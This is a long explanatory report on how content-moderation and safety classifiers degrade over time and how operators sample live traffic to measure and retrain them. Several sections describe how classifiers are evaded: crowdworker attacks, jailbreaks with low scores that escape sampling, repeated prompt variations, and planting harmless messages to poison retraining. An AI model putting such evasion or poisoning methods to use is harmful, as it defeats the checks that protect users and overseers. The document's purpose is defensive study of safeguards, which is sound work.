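The Chinese collection covers by far the longest period and shows almost no decay. *HALTT* (2026), a study of hateful vocabulary over more than a century, reports that earlier work consistently found sharp drops in performance on text distant in time from the training data, but the Chinese result doesn't fit that pattern.

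### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the difference comes from how researchers collected the posts. Those who built the first English collection searched Twitter for terms including the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking contest. The contest came up mainly in the later tweets, so a time-ordered split put most of the abuse of its contestants in the test data. The annotators knew who the contestants were and labelled attacks on the women as sexist. The contestants' names were not in the earlier tweets, so a classifier trained on those tweets tended to miss the abuse unless a tweet also contained a word like "girls" or "her".

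The Chinese researchers had searched for general terms such as "feminism" and "gender discrimination", which return similar posts every year. Jin and colleagues conclude that changes in topic caused most of the decay they found. They didn't study other kinds of language change, such as words that acquire new meanings.

Most of the loss was in recall, as with malware detectors. On the first English collection, Jin and colleagues' best model detected 84% of abusive tweets in the shuffled test and 40% in the time-ordered one, while its precision on abusive tweets rose from 83% to 88%.

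Jin and colleagues also gave both test sets to OpenAssistant, a general chat model that had not been trained on this collection, and asked it to identify the abusive posts. It scored 0.643 on the shuffled test and 0.715 on the later tweets, which contained more swearing. The later tweets were therefore not harder in themselves, and the trained classifiers failed because of what they had learned from the older tweets.

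To keep the share of abuse constant, Jin and colleagues sorted the abusive and the harmless posts by date separately and used the most recent 15% of each for testing. The weakness of this design is that the two kinds of post in a test set can come from different months, which breaks one of Pendlebury and colleagues' rules for time-ordered tests. This might raise or lower a classifier's score, depending on what people were talking about in those months.

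Large language models also appear to become less accurate on newer posts if the base rate of hateful posts is ignored. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The best model, GPT-4o, had an F1 for hateful posts of 0.76 on posts from 2017 and 0.60 on those from 2022. Old training data is an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI trained GPT-4o on text up to October 2023. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely too heavily on older word associations, for which they have seen more examples.

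A drop in the share of hateful posts is a simpler explanation and accounts for most of the fall. One small model in the study correctly flagged no hateful posts in any year, yet its F1 for harmless posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. A model that passes every post would get those scores if the share of hateful posts fell from about half to about 30%. With its 2017 error rates and the 2022 mix of posts, GPT-4o would have scored about 0.64, so changes in language can explain only a small part of its decline.

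After these corrections, ordinary language change looks slow in quiet periods and abrupt when a big event brings in new names and words. The German classifier trained on the first year was 0.01 behind the classifier it was compared with in January 2020 and 0.12 behind two months later. None of the temporal studies measured how much of the text people had worded to evade a filter. Evasion can work immediately, as when Hosseini and colleagues' nine phrases went from clearly toxic to apparently harmless once they were typed differently.

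### Recent data against more data

If events cause most of the decay, a small amount of new data should be worth more than a large amount of old data. Florio and colleagues tested this by training both classifiers on different mixtures of tweets and applying them to February 2019. The scores are again macro F1:

| Training tweets | Number | AlBERTo | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2017 | 11,009 | 0.587 | 0.517 |
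| January 2019 | 2,000 | 0.673 | 0.592 |
| September 2018 to January 2019 | 9,991 | 0.679 | 0.624 |
| January 2019, plus 2015 to 2017 | 13,009 | 0.636 | 0.575 |
| September 2018 to January 2019, plus 2015 to 2017 | 21,000 | 0.667 | 0.611 |

Training on two thousand tweets from the previous month worked much better than training on eleven thousand old ones. Adding four more months of recent tweets barely helped AlBERTo and helped the simpler classifier a little. Adding the old tweets to the new ones made both classifiers worse, except that in December 2018 it raised the simpler classifier's score from 0.600 to 0.640 when only one month of recent data was used. Florio and colleagues estimated that training data stays useful for AlBERTo for at most six months.

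The advantage of recent tweets probably isn't all due to their topics. About 22% of the old tweets were hateful, compared with 9.8% of January's and 8.6% of February's, so a classifier trained on January's had also learned roughly the right proportion of hateful tweets. Twitter's software had also cut off the old tweets at 140 characters, while the newer ones were complete and about 50% longer. A developer who retrains on last month's traffic gets all of these benefits, whatever their causes, but this experiment can't show how quickly vocabulary alone goes out of date.

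Another approach is to keep a classifier from learning about passing events. Jin and colleagues removed from the first English collection words connected with particular topics, mostly names and hashtags from the cooking contest. The most thorough removal shrank the gap between the shuffled and time-ordered tests from 0.129 to 0.097, but it also lowered the time-ordered score from 0.747 to 0.721. A less thorough removal left that score nearly unchanged, at 0.750. The classifier became more stable mainly because it did worse on the shuffled test, so the added stability is of little use to an operator.

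### Paying people to fool the classifier

Training on new tweets keeps a classifier up to date with the news but does little to prepare it for evasions that nobody has tried yet. For *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to invent such evasions. The workers tried to write messages that a classifier trained on Wikipedia discussion comments would pass but that would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with a stranger. Each worker could score up to five points per round, with two tries at each point. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and began another round. From the second round on, a message counted only if both the original classifier and the newest one passed it.

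They ran three rounds. For comparison, they also trained a classifier on 3,000 offensive messages that workers had written without trying to fool anything. The table gives F1 for offensive messages:

| Test messages | Original | Trained on ordinary offensive messages | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
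| Ordinary offensive messages | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Round 1 attacks | 0 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Round 2 attacks | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Round 3 attacks | 0 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.60 |

The classifiers under attack were bound to score zero, because Dinan and colleagues kept only messages that those classifiers had passed. Of the two classifiers that each had 3,000 extra training messages, the one trained on attacks scored 0.60 on round 3 attacks and the one trained on ordinary offensive messages scored 0.14. But the classifier trained on attacks lost five points on the original Wikipedia comments, while the other lost one.

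The attacks changed as the easy ones stopped working. About 18% of the ordinary offensive messages contained profanity, compared with only 2.6% of attacks in the first round and 1.2% in the third. Workers turned to negation, figures of speech and insults that require some world knowledge to understand. The workers' average scores fell from round to round, so fooling the classifier was getting harder. But they still found another thousand messages in every round, and the third classifier would also have scored zero at first against attacks aimed at it.

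In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran a larger version with 20 trained annotators, who wrote 41,255 entries over four rounds. In the last three rounds, half the entries were minimal rewrites that made a hateful text harmless or the reverse. These teach a classifier not to rely on single words. Vidgen and colleagues tested their classifiers on HateCheck, a set of short sentences that each test one skill, such as handling negation. The error rate fell from 40% for the first round's classifier to 5% for the fourth's.

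Annotators trying to earn a point by fooling the classifier may write things that no real abuser would. In Vidgen and colleagues' second round, some annotators took a sentence pattern that fooled the classifier and repeated it with different groups' names, and others wrote unrealistic entries to satisfy the instructions. Vidgen and colleagues banned the patterns and, from the third round, sent annotators to real hate sites for inspiration. They also found that accuracy dropped substantially on entries by annotators whose work was missing from the training data. The classifier had partly learned the habits of a few writers, so the researchers then had annotators absent from the training data write half of each test set.

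Di Bonaventura and colleagues later ran the four successive classifiers on their Reddit posts. Averaged over 2017 to 2022, macro F1 was 0.598 for the first, 0.553 for the second, 0.564 for the third and 0.592 for the fourth. The three rounds that had nearly eliminated errors on HateCheck did not improve performance on ordinary posts. HateCheck's sentences are also invented, which may be why the two tests gave such different results.

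This is good evidence that invented attacks don't protect a classifier against ordinary language change. It is weaker evidence about evasion, because few people on Reddit were trying to get past these classifiers. To settle that question, researchers would have to collect texts that real users wrote to get past a filter and test whether training on earlier invented attacks helped a classifier catch them. Neither Dinan and colleagues nor Vidgen and colleagues did this. Until someone does, it makes sense to add invented attacks to recent traffic in the training data, and to keep a separate test set of ordinary text to detect losses like the five-point drop on Wikipedia comments.

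### When the classifier changes without notice

Perspective itself also changed over this period. In its early years it gave high scores to harmless sentences that mentioned a race, a religion or a sexual orientation. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) attributes this to the training comments, where these identities appeared mostly in abusive remarks, and reports that Perspective had improved greatly by 2020. Jigsaw released another new model in 2022, but *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) still found serious gaps in several categories of toxic language. Retraining may also have helped with new vocabulary. When Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced a word in a sentence with a recently coined synonym, Perspective's verdict changed 2.9% of the time and GPT-4o's changed 9.4% of the time.

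Jigsaw replaced the model behind Perspective without changing the web address or giving version numbers, and told users that it could not announce every change. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how this affected old results, using RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models produce abuse. The collection's creators had scored it with Perspective before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts in February 2023, the number above the usual threshold of 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

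Similarly, a forum that had fixed its threshold in 2020 would have seen the flagged share of texts like these drop from 22% to 12% with no change in what people wrote. Its staff might have concluded that users had become more polite or had learned to evade the filter.

Changes in Perspective's toxicity scores over time led researchers to wrong conclusions. HELM, a public comparison of language models run from Stanford, used Perspective scores taken when each model was added. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs from all 37 models in April 2023, when the comparison was about six months old, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. Rescoring the same outputs from a method for making models less toxic, published only months earlier, lowered its main toxicity measure from 33.2% to 23.6%. Any newer method compared with the published figure would have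 looked better than it was.

Pozzobon and colleagues asked the owners of toxicity-scoring services to number their versions and announce updates, and asked researchers to rescore old texts before using them in comparisons. They also proposed that the HELM benchmark keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever a new model was added. Because the texts stay the same, any change in their scores must come from the classifier. An operator who buys classification from another company can use the same check to tell whether a shift in scores comes from an update or a change in traffic.

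That check will be impossible to run on Perspective after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day. Jigsaw accepted requests for access and higher limits only until February 2026, and it is not helping users move to a replacement. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, counted 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and point out that nobody will be able to recompute the scores in those papers after the service closes. They have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections so that developers of new classifiers can compare their results with them. These scores all come from one late version of Perspective, so they do not show how an earlier version would have scored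 the same texts.

Thresholds set for Perspective won't carry over to a replacement either. Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic. Even if a score of 0.9 had meant a 90% chance of toxicity in that set, it would mean about a 32% chance on a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, because this probability, like precision, depends on how common toxic comments are.

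The replacements have some of the old problems. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI's free moderation service offers a model under a name ending in "latest", and that the model behind that name may change. Guard models with downloadable weights, such as Llama Guard, stay the same until their users replace them, but many take their definition of harm from a written prompt, and people seldom track versions of these prompts. An operator who saves both the weights and the prompt can run the old and new versions on the same traffic before switching, and use the difference to set a new threshold.

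## Learning from live traffic: production sampling since 2022

Running two versions of a classifier on the same traffic shows where they disagree, but someone has to read the messages to find out which version is right. Production sampling means drawing live messages for labelling, either to measure a classifier or to retrain it. Harmful messages are so rare in most traffic that the results depend heavily on which messages the operator picks.

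OpenAI published an early and detailed account of how it learned from live traffic in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes the model behind the company's moderation service. The model gives each text eight scores, one each for sexual content, sexual content involving minors, hate, hateful threats, violence, extremely graphic violence, self-harm and harassment.

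### Starting without live data

A new classifier needs labelled examples before anyone can use it to find more. OpenAI's team had trouble finding public examples of self-harm and graphic violence, so they had GPT-3 write some. They filled in templates with different details, such as the type of text, the narrator's age and a word that had to appear. They used the results as a first training set and to train their human labellers.

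Public datasets existed for other categories, but they consisted largely of short texts from sites such as Twitter and Wikipedia. The prompts OpenAI received were usually much longer and often included several worked examples of a task. One version of the model gave high hate scores to texts containing a "#", probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets.

Markov and colleagues measured how much this mismatch mattered by training on three sets of data and testing on live traffic. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise precision across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the base rate.

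| Training data | Self-harm | Hate | Violence | Harassment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public texts | 0.063 | 0.417 | 0.490 | 0.258 |
| The same, plus 69,000 synthetic texts | 0.086 | 0.551 | 0.532 | 0.326 |
| The same, plus 60,000 labelled live texts | 0.621 | 0.843 | 0.640 | 0.453 |

The live texts helped far more than a slightly larger number of synthetic ones, so the improvement did not come simply from having more data. Synthetic texts could even make the model worse, as happened when the team added twice as many unchecked machine-written texts to an already large labelled collection.

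The team also got some use out of live traffic that nobody had labelled. They trained the classifier together with a second network, called a critic, which looked for differences between the classifier's internal representations of public and live texts. The classifier was penalised for any difference the critic found, so it had to rely on features that both kinds of text shared. With only public labels, 100,000 unlabelled live messages raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the team had labelled live texts, the same method added just 0.011 for self-harm and lowered the hate score from 0.843 to 0.818. (An operator can also let a classifier label traffic for its own retraining, which researchers have since tested on time-ordered data.)

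OpenAI could not release its traffic, but *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), from the University of California, San Diego, reports a similar mismatch in data that other researchers can check. The team sampled prompts from the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. Users had been told that the demo might reuse what they wrote. The researchers kept only the first message of each conversation, discarded the few that were not in English, removed personal information and labelled the prompts themselves. Of the 10,166 prompts, 7.1% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreak attempts.

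Existing tools missed most of the toxic prompts. At their recommended settings, OpenAI's moderation service caught 11.7% and Perspective caught 2.7%. Part of the gap may come from differing definitions, since neither company built its service around Lin and colleagues' idea of toxicity. A fairer comparison is between copies of one small language model that the researchers trained on different collections:

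| Training data | Precision | Recall | Recall on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's online comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 4.7% |
| ConvAbuse, abuse aimed at earlier chatbots | 59.5% | 46.7% | 32.3% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 36.9% | 67.5% | 37.7% |
| Six older collections combined | 50.2% | 37.2% | 5.1% |
| ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% |

Social media posts usually state opinions, while chatbot users ask questions or give instructions. A jailbreak may be a long, polite request, and a training set of insults contains little text like that. Training on all six older collections combined gave lower recall on jailbreaks than training on ConvAbuse alone.

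Lin and colleagues took all their prompts from the same two weeks and split them at random into training and test data. The last row therefore shows how much training on the right kind of traffic helps, but not how long the benefit lasts.

### OpenAI's sampling loop

Once OpenAI had a rough classifier, it could use the classifier's scores to decide which live messages people should label. This is active learning, which Pendlebury and colleagues also used to choose apps for labelling. Markov and colleagues repeated these steps:

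1. Draw a large random batch of live messages, mask personal information and score every message with the latest model.
2. Choose messages for labelling in three ways: some at random, some from those that score above a threshold in any category, and some from those with scores closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain.
3. Pool the selected messages and adjust the mix so that large groups do not crowd out small ones. The team grouped messages by metadata and weighted each group by the square root of its size, so a group 100 times as large as another gets about ten times as many labels.
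4. Label the messages, retrain the model and start again.

To test the loop, the team started with 6,000 labelled public texts and ran three rounds. In each round, the current model scored 500,000 live messages, and the team labelled about 2,000 of them. They then repeated the experiment with random selection.

| Label | Share of random sample | Share of active-learning sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
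| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| None of the eight categories | 96.57% | 59.54% |

At these rates, finding 100 messages about self-harm takes labeling about 111,000 messages sampled at random, or about 5,400 chosen by active learning. Active learning found 10 to 22 times as many harmful messages as random sampling, depending on the category. The largest ratio, for hateful threats, is also the least certain. If the table covers the roughly 6,000 messages that each method selected, the random sample contained only about two hateful threats, so one more or fewer would have changed the ratio substantially.

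The classifier improved more with active learning than with random sampling in all eight categories. Markov and colleagues report gains of up to tenfold for rare categories, which is possible only if the starting score is 0.1 or lower. They tested on about 5,500 live messages. A random sample of that size would include about five messages on self-harm and one or two hateful threats, so either the scores for rare categories are very noisy or the test set had more harmful messages than ordinary traffic. If it had more harmful messages, precision on real traffic would be lower than in the test.

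### A hundred misses in ten million messages

Active learning is good at finding training examples, but an operator who also wants to know how much harm gets through must correct for how the messages were chosen. Suppose the example service from earlier now receives about ten million messages a day, 1,000 of them harmful. The classifier flags 900 of the harmful messages and misses the other 100, which are among roughly ten million unflagged messages. The operator can pay for 10,000 labels.

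A uniform random sample includes one unflagged message in 1,000, so it contains 0.1 misses on average. On about nine days out of ten, the reviewers find none and the estimate is zero. On most of the other days they find one, which represents 1,000 messages, so the estimate is ten times the real number of 100. Finding no misses is also weak evidence that there are few. As a rule of thumb, if reviewers find none in n randomly sampled messages, the operator can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is no higher than 3/n. In this case that limit is 3,000 misses, thirty times the real number.

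Now suppose that 80 of the 100 misses are among the 100,000 messages that scored just below the threshold. If the operator spends all 10,000 labels there, each message has a 1 in 10 chance of selection, and reviewers find 8 misses on average. Each one stands for ten, so the estimate is 80. The general formula is

estimated misses = Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the misses that reviewers find

where πᵢ is the probability that message i was selected for labelling. The number found will vary, usually between about 3 and 13, so a single day's estimate could be anywhere from 30 to 130. Pooling a week of samples would narrow the range considerably.

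The other 20 misses received very low scores and had no chance of being selected for this sample. The formula gives the right answer on average only if every message has some chance of selection, so buying more labels under the same sampling rule wouldn't correct the estimate.

With twenty hidden misses, the operator would slightly overestimate recall, calculating 92% (900 out of 980) when the true figure is 90%. But if a new jailbreak adds 480 more harmful messages a day, all with very low scores, the estimate stays at 92% while true recall falls to 61%. New attacks are especially likely to get such scores because their senders keep the wordings that get past the classifier.

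Some labels therefore have to go to randomly chosen messages, whatever their scores. A random sample is unlikely to find a small attack, since even 10,000 random labels would include only 0.5 of these 500 hidden misses on average. But if a jailbreak produced 10,000 low-scoring harmful messages a day, 2,000 random labels would include at least one of them on about 86% of days. Random labels also show what ordinary traffic looks like, which a classifier needs to learn if 40% of its other new examples are harmful.

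To look for smaller attacks, an operator can use software to group low-scoring messages by similarity and have reviewers read one or two from every group that did not exist last month. If those 500 misses all use the same strange template, they may form a group of their own, and a reviewer might need to read only one. The method fails if the attackers vary their wording enough or write something that looks like a common request. As of 2022, Markov and colleagues had not tried selecting messages for diversity because it took too much computing power.

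To reduce the labelling for *ToxicChat*, Lin and colleagues treated every prompt that Perspective scored below about 0.04 as harmless, which saved about 60% of the work. In a trial, this rule missed one of 48 toxic prompts, but with so few examples, the true share missed could be as high as about 11%. Lin and colleagues also calculated recall only on prompts that people had labelled, which left out any toxic prompts below the cutoff, the ones Perspective had misjudged most. Perspective's real recall may therefore have been even lower than 2.7%.

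### Late, mistaken and planted labels

These calculations assume that reviewers are always right. Suppose they wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 harmless messages as harmful. A random sample of 10,000 would then produce about ten false misses, compared with 0.1 real ones, and the operator would estimate 10,000 misses a day when there are 100. Near the threshold, reviewers would find about 8 real misses and at least 10 false ones, since borderline messages are harder to judge. Before weighting anything, the operator needs a second person to check each apparent miss, which takes little time because there are so few.

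Overall agreement between labellers does not reliably show whether this problem exists. In a trial by Lin and colleagues, four labellers agreed on 96.1% of 720 prompts, but only 7.2% of the prompts were toxic. Two people who each labelled a random 7.2% of the prompts toxic would still agree on about 87% of the full set. Lin and colleagues therefore had two people review each prompt, resolved every conflict by discussion, and used GPT-4 to look for toxic prompts that both reviewers had missed.

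A labeller who marked every message in a random sample of OpenAI's traffic as harmless would have been right 96.6% of the time. So for each category, Markov and colleagues instead had auditors check ten messages that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the model scored above 50%, then calculated F1 from the auditors' verdicts. They also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used it to score the other, flagging messages where the model disagreed with the existing label. If auditors found wrong labels on more than 30% of a sample of the flagged messages, the team relabelled all the flagged messages.

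At one message a minute, one person needs about four working weeks to label 10,000 messages, not counting second readings or arguments over the definition. A jailbreak can spread in the meantime, as phishing attacks did on Facebook. An operator can shorten the delay by having a language model label the messages first, but that model may miss the same disguised requests as the classifier. Labellers also can't identify some harmful requests right away, because a request can look harmless until the same account sends ten more.

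Attackers can exploit the sampling, most easily through labels that users supply, such as reports and thumbs-down ratings. If the operator does all the labeling, attackers can still influence which messages it labels. Suppose they send 100,000 harmless messages that contain an unusual phrase and score just below the threshold. This doubles the borderline traffic, so the same 10,000 labels find 4 real misses instead of 8. Half of the new training examples also teach the classifier that the phrase is harmless. The attackers can then add the phrase to harmful requests, much as the spammers did with innocent words in Dalvi and colleagues' game.

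An operator can limit the damage from planted messages by removing near-duplicates and capping the number of training examples from any one account. OpenAI's square-root weighting would also help if the metadata identified the accounts sending the messages. Attackers can get around these limits by using many accounts and varying their messages, but that takes more work. The operator also has to keep planted messages out of the test set, or testing may not reveal the damage.

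### Reading conversations in clusters

Companies also have reasons not to let staff read large samples of private conversations. Anthropic built Clio to summarise how people use its Claude models without anyone reading most of the text (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then converts each description into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and groups similar descriptions together. A language model names and summarises each group, and Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

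Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category. It also showed how live traffic differs from public datasets such as WildChat, which contained many requests to write prompts for image generators. On Claude.ai, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at over 10% of conversations.

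Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for errors in Anthropic's existing misuse classifiers. They took a random sample of Claude.ai conversations and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each one was on a scale of 1 to 5. For each cluster of conversations, they compared the average rating with the share the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so either measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Clusters where the two measures diverged were candidates for a closer look.

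The classifiers flagged too many conversations in some harmless clusters:

- People asking for help with résumés, perhaps because these contain the kind of personal details that also appear in attempts to track someone.
- Programming questions related to security or networking.
- Dungeons & Dragons players discussing the combat statistics of monsters.

The classifiers also flagged too few conversations in other clusters. They often missed requests to translate sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules forbid. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an "uncensored" novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Some of the unflagged conversations may have been harmless, and Claude may have refused some of the harmful ones.

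This comparison treats the language model's rating as correct. It is good for finding a whole class of mistakes, such as the Dungeons & Dragons conversations, because a person can look at the cluster and see what went wrong. It can't give a reliable recall figure, and an attack that fools both the classifier and the rating model won't stand out.

Clio also found abuse that no classifier could have detected from a single conversation. In one case, many accounts requested search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was allowed, but the accounts were part of an automated network, which Anthropic banned. Analysts also ran Clio after Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024 and before that year's US elections. Both times, they expected new kinds of misuse but did not know what these would look like.

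In the worked example, Clio might find the 500 messages that share a template but would probably miss 20 unrelated ones. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a pattern is absent.

Clio's privacy protections also depend on how it is used. When Anthropic studies general usage, it discards clusters that come from too few accounts and has a model remove any summary containing private information. In safety investigations, it turns both protections off because small clusters may matter most, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Researchers have begun to test the protections for general usage. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from Clio's summaries.

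### Traffic that providers cannot keep

An operator can sample only the text it has stored. Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Anthropic left customers with these agreements out of Clio, even for safety investigations. It keeps the safety classifier results for these customers, so it can see when the share of flagged messages falls, but without the text it can't find out why.

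Retention rules at the two companies vary by product:

| Product | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| ChatGPT, temporary chats | Up to 30 days for safety purposes |
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default |
| Claude Fable and Mythos models, business use | 30 days by default |
| Claude chats flagged for breaking the rules | Text for up to 2 years, classifier scores for up to 7 |

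OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* give the ChatGPT rules, and its developer documentation gives the API rule. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets the 30-day rule for Fable and Mythos, and the longer periods for flagged chats apply to both consumer and commercial accounts.

These rules limit how long after a conversation researchers can still label it. If they discover a new jailbreak 45 days after people began using it, Anthropic can no longer search the first two weeks of business traffic to see how often it worked. After a month, most of the remaining text from business use of these models is text that the safety systems flagged, which is unsuitable for measuring recall because it excludes the harmful text they missed.

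Data retention became a commercial dispute in 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models, including from customers who had zero-retention agreements for older ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A classifier that checks each message separately cannot detect the pattern across them.

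Banks, hospitals and law firms objected that they could not let another company store their data. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. In August, OpenAI promised to keep zero retention available and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). The customer holds the text, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with a key that only the customer has. Software looks for patterns across conversations, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for review because the law requires it to report them. The system is for business and API customers, and consumer plans never had zero retention (The Next Web, *OpenAI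 previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*).

Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September and let eligible customers use Fable without retention in the meantime. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes software that analyses a rolling window of traffic in the customer's own cloud storage and sends alerts to the customer. A public beta followed in November.

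Both systems can connect messages that look harmless on their own, as Clio did with the keyword requests, but they give the provider much less to learn from. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff cannot review the stored conversations and that the company does not use them to train models or classifiers. The customer's security team can investigate an alert to find out whether it was false. But Anthropic cannot draw a random sample of the traffic that produced no alert, so it can't measure recall on that customer's traffic directly. It has to retrain its classifiers on text from other sources, such as consumer chats, volunteers or synthetic examples, which may differ from a bank's traffic as much as tweets differed from the prompts OpenAI received in 2022.

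## New users, new languages and new uses, 2023 to 2026

The consumer chats that providers can still store and learn from now come from a much broader group of people than in 2023. About 80% of ChatGPT's weekly users in early 2023 had typically male names, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). By July 2025, slightly more than half had typically female names, and about 10% of the world's adults used the product. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) applied automated classifiers to a representative sample of conversations and found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, adds that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

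These trends continued in 2026. By June more than half of active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic were the most common, but Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had gained share fastest since July 2023. India's user base doubled between January and November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). Adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of all messages in mid-2025, but OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that within a year people over 35 had increased their share in almost every country, and by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia. Requests to make, find or analyse images and other media had reached 7.8% of messages, which matters for any text-only classifier.

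In the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that usage, by contrast, had become slightly more concentrated in the countries that already used Claude most. But what people used Claude for changed quickly. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total on Claude.ai and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because many students were on winter break. An operator therefore can't assume that its own traffic is changing the way another company describes.

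Traffic also changes even when the users stay the same. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 crowdworkers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their full ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. They labelled a conversation "expressing" if the user mainly shared feelings, statements or reflections. For 449 long-term users, they compared the first three active months with the last three, typically 20 months later. The share of expressing conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points overall, and it rose for 81% of these users. The participants were mostly young people who do paid work online, so the size of the change may not hold for other users. OpenAI, which counts messages and defines the category differently, put expressing at only 11% of use worldwide.

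### What usage counts can tell an operator

These studies measured a change in the mix of texts, known as covariate shift, and none of them tested a safety classifier. A classifier that is as accurate on the new texts as on the old ones would not become less accurate because of this shift. Operators can use the usage counts only to decide where to look for errors.

OpenAI's charts also leave out some of the people who matter most for safety. They exclude users under 18, and the chart of how use deepens over time also excludes banned users. The ranking of fast-growing languages covers only languages with at least a million active users.

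An operator can easily overlook a classifier's failure in a language, even one with a million users. ChatGPT has more than a billion users, so a million is at most 0.1% of them. If harmful messages are as common in that language as elsewhere and the classifier misses every one, overall recall falls by about a tenth of a percentage point. To notice the failure, the operator would have to measure recall in that language separately. A random sample of 10,000 messages from all users would be too small for this, because it would include only about ten messages in the language, probably all harmless.

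Traffic also changes with the calendar. Anthropic's later Economic Index (2026) found that personal use rose from about 35% of chats on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends, with more requests for emotional support and medical advice. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. An operator who compares a Sunday with the previous Friday will find drift every week. Comparing Sundays with Sundays avoids this weekly effect, and labelling samples from every day of the week keeps weekend conversations from being underrepresented.

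### How a new language causes both kinds of error

Developers build most guard models by taking a general language model and training it further on labelled examples of harm. If the text used in both stages of training is mostly English, the classifier may give a harmful request in Burmese a low score. It may also flag harmless Burmese messages, because its training data included too little Burmese for it to distinguish ordinary messages from harmful ones.

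Length is another problem. Language models read text as tokens, and developers usually build the list of tokens from text that is mostly English. A common English word is often one token, while a Burmese word may take several. Suppose a long conversation takes four times as many tokens in Burmese as in English. A classifier that reads at most 2,000 tokens would cover only a quarter as much of the Burmese version, and reading all of it would take about four times as much computation.

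Developers often make up for missing examples by translating English ones. The translations can include English insults but leave out slurs that exist only in Urdu. A classifier trained on them also doesn't learn that some everyday Urdu expressions are harmless even though they sound like threats when taken literally.

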